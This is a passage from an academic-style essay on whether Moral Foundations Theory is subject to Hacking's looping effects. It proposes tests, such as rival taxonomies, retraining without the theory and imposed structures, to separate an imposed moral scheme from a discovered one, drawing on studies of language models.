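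People could also change without learning the label. Hacking describes schools that put children classified as hyperactive in bare classrooms with curtained windows and a teacher dressed in plain black. The classification affected the children through the room as well as through anything they heard about themselves. Similarly, a political campaign could use MFT to decide which voters receive messages about loyalty. After years of such messages, those voters might care more about loyalty, even if they had never heard of a moral foundation.

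This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it happens. The experiment with a model built on duty-based principles shows that this sort of influence can change moral views, but it didn't lead anyone to revise a theory.

Experts revise classifications for many reasons, and a revision is part of a looping effect only if the classification helped cause the change that prompted the revision. The several changes to MFT's list therefore do not by themselves show looping. The clearest candidate is the split of fairness into equality and proportionality, which Atari and colleagues made because the two concerns turned out to be different. They did not argue that people once had a single concern for fairness and divided it after learning about MFT.

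### Are models changed by the classification?

Language models do change when researchers train them on foundation-labelled data. The clearest example is MoralCLIP, which Condez and colleagues trained to group pictures and captions by their foundation labels. In Cooper's terms this is a real change, like the change in the woman's weight, because the model itself is measurably different.

MoralCLIP still differs from Hacking's cases, in which the diagnosis described the patients it changed. The labels that changed MoralCLIP described pictures. A model is itself classified when researchers give it the MFQ and publish its scores. If a company saw that its model scored low on sanctity and trained the next version to score higher, the company's response to the score would change the model, much as the bare classroom changed the children.

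A closer parallel would be a published description of language models that changed how later models answer. Papers now report that language models favour care and fairness over loyalty and sanctity. Later models may be trained on web copies of those papers and learn that language models answer this way, which could make their own answers more lopsided. This is speculation, and any such effect would be hard to detect because models also learn similar preferences from ordinary text and from companies' post-training.

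### Does looping require awareness?

Whether models can be subject to looping depends partly on whether looping requires the thing classified to know about its classification. In 1986 the anthropologist Mary Douglas raised this problem using the example of microbes. Doctors classify some microbes as harmful and attack them with drugs, the microbes evolve resistance, and doctors have to revise their beliefs about them. Hacking replied that microbes adapt without being aware of what people are doing to them, so they remain an indifferent kind.

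That reply is hard to reconcile with Hacking's own examples. He says that refugees who speak no English can acquire the characteristics of "women refugees" because of how others classify them. He also says that the loop can work through the families of children with severe autism, who may not know the word themselves. Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, reports the critics' point that some of Hacking's cases no longer qualify if each person must be aware of the classification.

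Khalidi argues that a looping effect doesn't require awareness, and uses dogs as the main example. People picked out the tamer wolves, or the wolves selected themselves by scavenging near human settlements. People then bred the tamest animals over many generations, which changed them so much that people needed new categories, first for dogs and later for breeds such as golden retrievers. Individual dogs also learn from training and may be dimly aware of what their owners want, but most of the change came from breeding, which required no awareness from the dogs.

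Cooper reaches a similar conclusion by asking why awareness should matter so much. Only people change because they know how others describe them. Bacteria are likewise the only things that change because of antibiotics, yet nobody thinks this makes them a fundamentally different sort of kind. This is a good argument against treating awareness as the boundary between natural and social science, but it doesn't show that awareness makes no difference. *Identifying the Explanatory Domain of the Looping Effect* (Vesterinen, 2020) reports Allen's (2021) argument that people's reactions are special because people can be wrong about whether they belong to a kind and, unlike wolves, can pretend to belong to one.

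Language models are a hard case for both sides of this argument. If looping requires awareness of being classified, knowing the scheme isn't enough. Han and colleagues found that models could match questionnaire items to their categories very accurately, but a model can do that without knowing that anyone has classified it. Models can also come fairly close to a requested MFQ score, so they can fake a profile at least in the thin sense of generating it on demand. Hacking briefly discussed intelligent machines in 1999. He thought the feedback involved too little self-conscious knowledge to make them interactive kinds, and expected people to renegotiate the concepts later.

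If looping doesn't require awareness, models are much more like Khalidi's dogs. Fine-tuning resembles training a single dog, and repeatedly filtering a model's output to train its successor resembles breeding. A filter that keeps only clear examples of one foundation could change later models' writing even though no model had information about the filter.

But dropping the awareness requirement doesn't make the whole cycle a looping effect. In Khalidi's account, people revised their categories as the animals changed, whereas researchers who fine-tune a model on five foundations usually test it on the same five. They are more like dog-show judges who keep the same description of the ideal spaniel while breeders, hoping to win prizes, produce dogs that match it.

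### When the classification stays still

In *Kinds of People*, Hacking calls the people whom scientists classify "moving targets", because research on them changes them and makes the old description out of date. The main difference is that the worry about MFT is almost the opposite: its description might stay up to date because datasets, models and perhaps people come to fit it.

On Tsou's definition this couldn't be looping, since nobody has to revise anything. Labelling theory in sociology already covers the first half of looping. As Laimann explains, it describes how people change in response to a label, as when a teenager whom everyone calls a delinquent begins to act like one. Hacking added the second half, in which the changed people no longer fit the old idea of the category and experts revise that idea.

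Other philosophers use the term more broadly. Vesterinen cites several who hold that looping can stabilise a kind as well as unsettle it, including Kuorikoski and Reijula in *Looping kinds and social mechanisms*. Vesterinen calls feedback congruent when it makes people fit a classification better, and incongruent when it makes them fit worse. One example of congruent feedback concerns schizophrenia in the United States, where people with the diagnosis tend to hear harsh voices. In Ghana and India, where patients and their families often don't know the diagnosis, the voices can be playful or offer guidance. Vesterinen suggests that Western expectations of a devastating illness help make the illness devastating. Too much else differs between the countries to isolate the effect of the label, but the comparison shows how a description could help maintain the pattern it describes.

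Hauswald (2016), in *The Ontology of Interactive Kinds*, sorts looping effects by whether they affect individuals, categories or kinds. In 2007, Hacking still thought that classifications interact with people, but he no longer thought that interactive kinds formed a distinct class. For moral foundations theory, it's therefore more useful to ask what changes, and why, than to argue over whether the foundations are interactive kinds.

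### Telling the processes apart

Suppose researchers ask people six questions about loyalty, three about country and three about family. Answers to any two country questions correlate at 0.5, as do answers to any two family questions. But the correlation between a country question and a family question is only 0.2. There are 15 pairs of questions, six within a topic and nine across topics, so the average correlation is

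(6 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.2) / 15 = 0.32

This scale is rather loose, so the researchers drop the three family questions to tighten it. The average correlation among the remaining questions is 0.5, and loyalty now looks like a single coherent concern, even though nobody's opinions have changed. This is circular measurement, in which researchers select material to fit the category and then find that it fits.

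Now suppose they keep all six questions, but schools spend ten years teaching that loyalty to family and loyalty to country are the same virtue. Pupils come to believe it, the correlation across topics rises to 0.5, and the average is again 0.5. This time, teaching the description has made it true, because people's opinions on the two topics are more closely related than they were before.

The two results look the same if researchers publish only the final correlation. To tell them apart, someone would have to ask the original six questions again. The average would go back to 0.32 if the researchers had only dropped questions, but stay at 0.5 if the lessons had worked.

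Suppose next that the schools cite the new, tighter results as a reason to keep teaching the lessons, and that pupils' opinions would drift apart again if the lessons stopped. That would be a stabilising loop, which could even maintain a pattern that existed before the lessons began, whereas a self-fulfilling description has to start out false. Finally, some pupils might resent the lessons and come to see loyalty to friends as a reason to defy their families and their country. If so many did this that researchers had to redefine loyalty, it would be looping in Hacking's sense.

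| Process | What changes | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking's looping | The people classified, then the classification | Experts have to revise the category because of changes that it helped to cause |
| Stabilising loop | The people or things classified, if they didn't fit already | A good fit keeps the category in use, and using it maintains the fit |
| Self-fulfilling description | The people or things classified | The description was false, and became true because people acted on it |
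| Circular measurement | Only the choice of material, questions or labels | The fit weakens on material that nobody chose or labelled to match the category |

Most of the links in the cycle meet the criterion for circular measurement, or at least strongly suggest it. Researchers filtered both the vignettes and the tweets for clear cases. When GPT-4o gave the software company a sanctity option about "cleansing the software", it added a label to the situation without changing managers' moral concerns about software. Hacking describes a similar adjustment in intelligence testing. When psychologists first gave IQ tests to women, the women averaged about 105, so the psychologists changed the questions until the average was 100. The equal averages then resulted from the choice of questions, so they couldn't show whether women and men were equally intelligent.

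MoralCLIP is a better example of a self-fulfilling description, provided that the description is about the model. The claim that the model grouped pictures by moral foundation would have been largely false before training and was much closer to true afterwards. Condez and colleagues intended this, so it isn't suspicious, but it would be a mistake to treat the trained model's organisation as a discovery about people.

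Repeated rounds of filtered synthetic data would be a stabilising loop if each round's tidier texts persuaded researchers to keep the same filter for the next one. This possibility deserves the most worry in the long run, because researchers would see no mismatch to alert them to a problem. With multiple personality, by contrast, the rising number of personalities was easy to notice. Laimann makes a related point, criticising the debate about Hacking for concentrating on kinds that keep changing and neglecting the problems that stabilising feedback can cause.

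Defenders of MFT can object that this treats every good fit as suspect. Scientists in every field choose clear specimens, and a chemist who purifies copper before measuring its melting point isn't reasoning in a circle. The melting point doesn't depend on how the chemist labels the sample, so the result can still be surprising. Some results about MFT have been surprising in this way, such as the finding that loyalty and authority nearly coincide inside the models that Yu and colleagues studied. But the comparison with copper gives MFT little support when the only result is that filtered loyalty scenes resemble one another.

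### Would a category produced by looping be real?

If people did start to judge by the five foundations because they had learned about them, the foundations wouldn't be imaginary. Khalidi points out that dogs and polystyrene are real, even though neither would exist without human choices. They depend on human minds for their origin, but they don't exist only in people's minds. Cooper says much the same about the symptoms of multiple personality, which were real even when ideas from popular culture had led to them, as with some patients who barked like dogs.

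The foundations would then be real in the same sense. Anna's reactions to the coach and the mayor would go together, her loyalty score would predict how she votes or whom she forgives, and a psychologist who ignored the foundations would miss something about her. The categories could be useful and judgments could cluster by foundation, even if neither had been true before the theory became popular.

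None of this would support the claim that the foundations are innate. According to MFT, the first draft of the moral mind comes before experience, whereas looping would change people through experience, such as reading a book about moral foundations. If anything, looping would weaken the case for innateness, because it would give a different explanation for the clusters that MFT's defenders cite.

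One reasonable reply from a defender is that a looping effect needs something to work on. Vesterinen writes that not every arbitrary claim will start one, since feedback works together with other causes, and Khalidi notes that people can't create whatever kinds they like. Physicists made the element roentgenium by fusing bismuth and nickel, but no technology could produce a stable element with 120 protons and 10 neutrons. So if people took to the five foundations easily, that may be because their minds were already organized that way.

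Ease of learning is some evidence for an innate system, but it is weak. People have used words like "loyalty" and "fairness" all their lives, so a scheme made of them is easy to learn. People also took to multiple personality quickly, and Hacking holds that it was a kind of person that had not existed before. If he is right, a category can spread fast without matching an inborn type.

The stronger reply is that the same category can be both innate and subject to looping. Hacking discusses childhood autism, which many researchers expect to have a biological cause. He imagines that they find this cause, which he calls pathology P. P would be an indifferent kind, since a neurological condition doesn't react to what doctors call it. The idea of autism would still change how autistic children and their families lived. Tsou likewise argues that a biological kind can remain stable while its label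 changes people's lives. Similarly, people could have an innate concern for loyalty and a newer habit of describing themselves as high in loyalty.

Hacking distinguishes two statements about high-functioning autism. The first is that there were no such people in 1950 and many in 2000, which he thinks is plainly false. The second, which he finds plausible, is that in 1950 this was not yet a way to be a person. Nobody thought of themselves that way or dealt with friends, employers and counsellors on that basis, and by 2000 people did. The same is surely true, in a similar way, of MFT. There were loyal people long before 2004, but none of them could have explained a family quarrel by saying that a relative's binding foundations were weaker than theirs.

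So evidence of looping wouldn't refute MFT's claim that the foundations are innate, just as a history of the diagnosis can't show that pathology P doesn't exist. But it would mean that psychologists could no longer use the clusters in people's answers in place of the missing evidence for innateness. To support the claim, they would need signs of the foundations in people the theory had not yet reached, including children too young to have learned it.

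## What tests could separate an imposed scheme from a discovered one?

The most useful test would run Moral Foundations Theory (MFT), a rival scheme and a made-up one through the same process, then check which best predicts how people judge cases that weren't written with any scheme in mind. Researchers could also retrain a model without any writing about MFT, group moral judgments without using a preset list, or force a model to follow MFT's list of foundations and measure how much performance it loses. None of these tests could show that the foundations are innate, but MFT's list could fail any of them, unlike most of the checks researchers have run on moral datasets.

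### A rival taxonomy: Morality as Cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of Morality as Cooperation (MAC) derives its categories from game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others do. According to MAC, morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and each kind of problem produces its own moral domain. *Mapping morality with a compass* (Curry, Chesters and Van Lissa, 2019) lists seven domains.

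| Domain | Problem of cooperation | Example of a wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Sharing resources with relatives | Neglecting a child |
| Group loyalty | Coordinating for mutual benefit | Betraying one's team |
| Reciprocity | Trading favours without being exploited | Accepting help and never returning it |
| Heroism | Settling a conflict by showing strength | Abandoning others out of cowardice |
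| Deference | Settling a conflict by giving way | Insulting an elder |
| Fairness | Dividing something that several people want | Taking the largest share |
| Property | Respecting whoever had something first | Stealing a bicycle |

MAC and MFT overlap on loyalty, authority and fairness, but they differ enough to be tested against each other. MAC separates family from group and reciprocity from fairness, and it predicts that care and sanctity aren't domains. Curry and colleagues argue that people can't judge a harm without knowing how it affects cooperation, since murder and self-defence both hurt someone. They make a similar argument about purity. Avoiding rotten fruit isn't a moral matter, but coughing in public without covering your mouth is, because it puts other people at risk.

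Van Leeuwen, van Lissa and colleagues (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation, Politics as Conflict*, tested one of these disagreements on about 1,400 people in the United States, Denmark and the Netherlands. Family values correlated with social conservatism even after controlling for group loyalty (partial correlation .55), while group loyalty had no clear independent link to conservatism. This counts against putting both under one foundation, and it fits the way loyalty has split in tests of MFT's own questionnaires. However, one conservatism scale asked about "traditional marriage", so overlapping questions may explain some of the link with family values.

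MAC has measurement problems too. Curry and colleagues wrote 154 items for its questionnaire and gave them to 1,392 British adults. For each domain they kept three items in each of two question formats, choosing those that best captured the domain and correlated with its other items. This favours finding seven factors, much as the selection of items for the MFQ-2 favoured six. They concluded that the results supported their seven factors and not MFT's five. But *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* reports that only the relevance half of the questionnaire fitted well in Curry and colleagues' study. Van Leeuwen and colleagues later found poor fit in samples from three countries, and the items for group loyalty, heroism and deference tracked those domains more closely in some countries than in others.

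Curry and two other colleagues also searched ethnographic records of 60 societies and found that people regarded all seven kinds of cooperation as good wherever the records mentioned their moral value. This is decent evidence that people value these kinds of cooperation, but not that they see them as seven separate categories. MAC is therefore a serious rival to MFT, but it isn't settled enough to be the standard for judging MFT.

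### An arbitrary taxonomy

Suppose someone sorts wrongs by whether they involve paper, food, clothing, vehicles or screens. Nobody thinks moral psychology divides this way, but a language model could easily write 200 scenes for each category. A clothing scene might show a coach putting on the winning opponents' shirt. If this scheme passes a test as well as Moral Foundations Theory does, passing that test isn't evidence for the theory.

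The arbitrary categories used as a control have to be learnable. Randomly shuffled foundation labels would be too weak a control, because MFT could outperform them merely by being consistent. Reblitz-Richardson used a better control, comparing the foundations with distinctions such as tense and topic.

Fu and Rizoiu's study would have benefited from a similar control. Their classifier got worse at predicting MFT's labels when they removed its seven MAC scores, but their main comparison doesn't include a version that replaces those scores with seven arbitrary ones, such as how much each text is about food or vehicles. Without that version, it's hard to tell how much of the benefit came from MAC and how much from having seven more scores of any kind. They also note that no public dataset has human labels for MAC, so a fair comparison of MFT and MAC would first require paying people to create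 one.

### A contest with invented numbers

To compare the schemes, researchers could take a random sample of 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. One group of people would rate how wrong each act was. Other people, who hadn't seen the ratings, would label the posts under each scheme. The researchers would then check how well each set of labels predicted some pattern in the ratings, such as the gap between conservatives' and liberals' average ratings of each post.

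A scheme with more categories tends to explain more by luck alone, so the comparison has to penalise extra ones. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is one way to do this. Measured against having no categories, a scheme's score is

n × ln(u) + (k − 1) × ln(n)

where n is the number of posts, u is the share of the variation left unexplained and k is the number of categories. Lower is better, and a score above zero is worse than using no categories. With 200 posts, each category after the first costs ln(200), or about 5.3 points. If the five foundations explained 20% of the variation, their score would be 200 × ln(0.8) + 4 × 5.3 = −44.6 + 21.2 = −23.4.

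The table compares this with invented results for three other schemes. Its last column uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which adds a penalty of only 2 points for each extra category.

| Scheme | Categories | Variation explained | BIC | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualizing and binding | 2 | 17% | −32.0 | −35.3 |
| Five foundations | 5 | 20% | −23.4 | −36.6 |
| Morality as Cooperation | 7 | 22% | −17.9 | −37.7 |
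| Objects | 5 | 2% | 17.2 | 4.0 |

On BIC, MFT's two broad groups do best, followed by its five foundations and then MAC, even though MAC explains more than the five foundations. That would suggest that the finer divisions add too little to be worth including, at least for predicting political differences. But AIC ranks the three moral schemes in the opposite order, so researchers who chose the penalty after seeing the results could make either MAC or the two groups the winner. It would be safer to fit each scheme on some of the posts and test it on the rest, because needless categories tend to make predictions about new posts worse.

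If the five foundations clearly outperformed the alternatives on several different outcomes, that would be evidence for MFT, because the posts were produced independently of the theory. If MFT and MAC tied, the ratings would give no reason to prefer either list. If a simple rating of how harmful each act seemed did better than both, the result would favour the harm-based account.

The choice of outcome could favor one theory over the other. According to Curry and colleagues, MFT's developers designed the relevance half of the MFQ to test whether people also count "conservative" concerns such as loyalty as moral, so using political differences as the outcome gives MFT an advantage. Researchers should also try outcomes with no obvious connection to politics, such as which offenders people would forgive. If a model writes the training data, they need to check that too. The model's own training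 probably included much more text about MFT than about MAC, and it could write better examples of loyalty than of heroism for that reason alone.

### Retraining without the theory

To find out whether a model learned the foundations from ordinary moral talk or from writing about MFT, researchers could train one copy on a full corpus and another on the same corpus with all writing about MFT removed. They would also need a third copy, trained on the corpus with an equal amount of unrelated text removed, because any change to the corpus can shift the results a little.

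Finding a loyalty direction in the model trained without text about MFT would show very little, since a direction for school would remain too. The distances between foundations are more informative. Yu and colleagues found loyalty and authority very close together in every model they studied. If removing the text brought the two even closer, writing about MFT had probably been helping to keep them apart. If none of the distances changed, ordinary writing would be enough to produce the whole arrangement. That would support MFT as a description of moral language, to the extent that the arrangement matched the theory, though people could have learned to talk that way for many reasons.

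Removing the theory completely would be difficult. A filter can easily find pages that contain the words "moral foundations", but a newspaper column about how conservatives prize loyalty, authority and purity conveys much of the scheme without naming it. Even a filter that caught 95% of 100,000 documents discussing the theory would leave 5,000. A broader filter could delete every page that mentions loyalty, authority and purity together, but it would also delete sermons and political speeches. The divisions might then fade because the filter had removed ordinary moral talk, which would wrongly look like evidence against MFT.

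Researchers could check the removal by asking the retrained model to name the foundations or complete items from the questionnaire. If the model couldn't, that would be some evidence that the removal worked, but text can influence a model that can't recite it. For a stricter check, researchers could plant an invented taxonomy in the corpus, like the one with the imaginary "bisder" and "ruper", in the same indirect ways that MFT appears. If the filter removed the invented taxonomy and the model showed no trace of it, the filter probably worked for MFT too.

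Cost is the other obstacle. Few university groups could afford to train a large model from scratch three times, let alone repeat each run to see how much the results vary by chance. Small models are much cheaper, but a small model may never learn MFT from scattered mentions. Removing those mentions would then change nothing, and the theory would seem to have passed the test.

An easier alternative would be to train only on text written before 2004, when Haidt and Joseph published the first list of moral foundations. This would exclude later text based on the list at least as thoroughly as any filter could. But older text differs from today's in many other ways, and it would still include Shweder's three ethics, which partly inspired MFT.

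### Grouping judgments without a list

Researchers could also ask people to explain, in their own words, what was wrong with each act, if anything. They would group similar explanations and only then compare the groups with the foundations. Separate groups for loyalty, authority and sanctity would favour MFT. A large group about honesty would count against its list, as would a single group that mixed loyalty with authority.

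Two studies have built lists of values from the bottom up in roughly this way, but from the output of language models instead of human moral judgments. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, started with 700,000 conversations between people and Anthropic's model Claude, and kept the 308,210 that called for subjective judgment. They then had Claude name the values that the assistant showed in each conversation, in one to four words and with no list to choose from. This produced 3,307 values, from "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of conversations, to rarities such as "filial piety". Software grouped the values by similarity of meaning, a model named the groups, and the researchers edited the names. The top level has five categories:

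- practical values (31.4% of all the values expressed)
- epistemic values, which concern knowledge and reasoning (22.2%)
- social values (21.4%)
- protective values (13.9%)
- personal values (11.1%)

None of the five top-level groups is a moral foundation, which is unsurprising for an assistant that spends much of its time on people's work. Huang and colleagues told the software to produce five groups, and would have got nine if they had asked for nine, so the number isn't a finding.

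The researchers also report that the values match "helpful, harmless, honest", the framework that guides Claude's training. This may mean that the training worked. But Claude also named the values, and it may describe conversations in the terms it learned in training, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Human reviewers approved the extracted values in 98.8% of the 80 conversations they checked, which shows that the names were reasonable, but other names might have been just as reasonable.

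Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, let the data influence the number of categories. Their method adapts an old idea in psychology, that the differences people care about end up as words in their language. They used models to extract values from a large body of model-written text, then removed near-duplicates, leaving 123 values. They measured these values in the answers of 33 language models, each under 21 different prompts, giving 693 "subjects". They used principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis, to see which values rose and fell together.

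A standard plot suggested five or six factors, and the researchers kept five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Empathy, equity and teamwork, which MFT would probably put under care, fairness and loyalty, were all strongly associated with the social responsibility factor.

Ye and colleagues then compared their factors with two versions of Schwartz's theory of human values, using penalised measures like those in the invented contest.

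| Scheme | Factors | CFI | RMSEA | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 5 | .68 | .12 | 265 | 1,145 |
| Schwartz, broad values | 4 | .56 | .10 | 340 | 1,484 |
| Schwartz, narrow values | 10 | .23 | .11 | 324 | 1,464 |

The new scheme scores best on three of the four measures, but its CFI is far below the usual standard and its RMSEA is slightly worse than the others'. AIC and BIC are only comparable when the schemes describe the same data, and the researchers tested their own scheme on half of the data and Schwartz's on all of it.

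The prompts also reintroduced Schwartz's theory. Of the 21 prompts that made the subjects differ from one another, 19 described values from that theory. They included instructions to desire "obeying all rules and laws" and to desire "having an exciting life", so it's hardly surprising that rule-following and risk-taking then appeared as factors. The prompts probably shaped the result a good deal, but they didn't determine all of it, since the analysis didn't simply return Schwartz's categories.

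The same could easily happen with human moral judgments. Someone asked about the friend who lied to her boss to protect her brother might write that "she was being a good sister". A model that knows MFT might shorten this to "loyalty", and the software would then group it with the coach and the mayor. To prevent this, researchers could group people's original words, or have people who had never heard of MFT summarise them. They should also try different numbers of groups and see which groups keep reappearing. Even then, software that compares wording may put two explanations together because both mention sisters. It would help to check whether people who judge one act in a group harshly also tend to judge the others harshly.

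### Forcing the structure and measuring the cost

Researchers can impose a structure on a model and see what the model loses, instead of looking for the structure in it. Yamauchi and Aizawa (2026) did this in *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* with a well-known psychological theory that arranges emotions in a circle by how pleasant and energetic they are. Similar emotions are neighbours and opposite ones face each other.

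They chose 12 emotions and trained language models to represent texts that expressed them. One training method pushed different emotions apart. Another required the similarity between any two emotions to match the angle between them on the circle. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well software could sort the texts by emotion. It also shows how closely the distances between emotions correlated with those in the psychological theory.

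| Model | Sorting, pushed apart | Sorting, circle | Match with theory, pushed apart | Match with theory, circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mE5 | .76 | .72 | .32 | .76 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | .76 | .64 | .31 | .75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | .73 | .58 | .36 | .73 |

The circle made the models easier to interpret, since a simple plot showed the emotions in order, but it made the emotions harder to tell apart. With only a few emotions, the circle did about as well as the other methods. It did worse as Yamauchi and Aizawa added more, because the emotions had to be closer together. Twelve evenly spaced emotions put neighboring ones 30° apart, and 24 would put them only 15° apart, while a model with hundreds of dimensions can put every pair at about 90°.

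The drop in performance from imposing the circle is weak evidence about whether the theory of emotion is right, because squeezing any set of labels onto a circle would crowd them. Yamauchi and Aizawa expect similar results from other theories simple enough to plot. To test the theory itself, researchers would also have to impose circles with the emotions in shuffled order. If the psychologists' order reduced performance clearly less than the shuffled orders did, the models' training text would already contain something like that order.

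The same test could work for MFT. Researchers could train a model to keep care and fairness close together, and loyalty, authority and sanctity close together, then measure how much worse it became at predicting people's judgments of new cases. They could do the same for all ten ways of dividing the five foundations into a pair and a trio. MFT's division should reduce accuracy the least if it reflects real structure. It would also rank first by chance one time in ten, so researchers would need to repeat the test with different texts and outcomes. They could also impose MAC's categories, but a fair comparison would have to account for MAC having more categories.

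### Reporting practices that keep the question open

Most research groups won't run any of these tests, but they can publish their data in a form that lets others run them. The simplest step is to record who wrote and labelled each item, and what they knew at the time. The record would show, for example, that GPT-4o both wrote and graded the software company's option of "cleansing the software". Anyone could then exclude such items and check whether a result still held.

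Labels should include "other", with space to name the concern, and annotators should be able to choose several foundations at once. Datasets should keep each annotator's answers as well as the combined label. Mixed cases seem to contain information that pure ones lack. When Reblitz-Richardson computed directions for dilemmas between two foundations, the directions for those two foundations accounted for part of the result, 2.7 times better than a mismatched pair did. But most of each dilemma's direction was specific to the conflict, so a collection of pure examples would leave it out.

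One model should write the items and an unrelated one should judge them, alongside people who haven't seen the list of foundations.

Researchers should also say beforehand what results would count against the scheme, especially if they plan to claim that a model's internal arrangement resembles the human one. As Yu and colleagues note, the relations between foundations in people's questionnaire answers vary a lot between societies, so a researcher who checks enough countries afterwards could probably find one that matches the model.

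Van Leeuwen and colleagues set a partly good example by registering nine hypotheses and a threshold for accepting them, though only after the data had been collected, and reporting that six had failed. They attributed most of the failures to poor measurement. They may well be right, but almost any theory could survive if its failures can be blamed on measurement, so researchers should also specify in advance how good the measurement has to be for a failure to count. For MFT, they could agree in advance to merge loyalty and authority if the two made the same predictions about people's judgments, or to add honesty if more than a tenth of people's own explanations were about lying.
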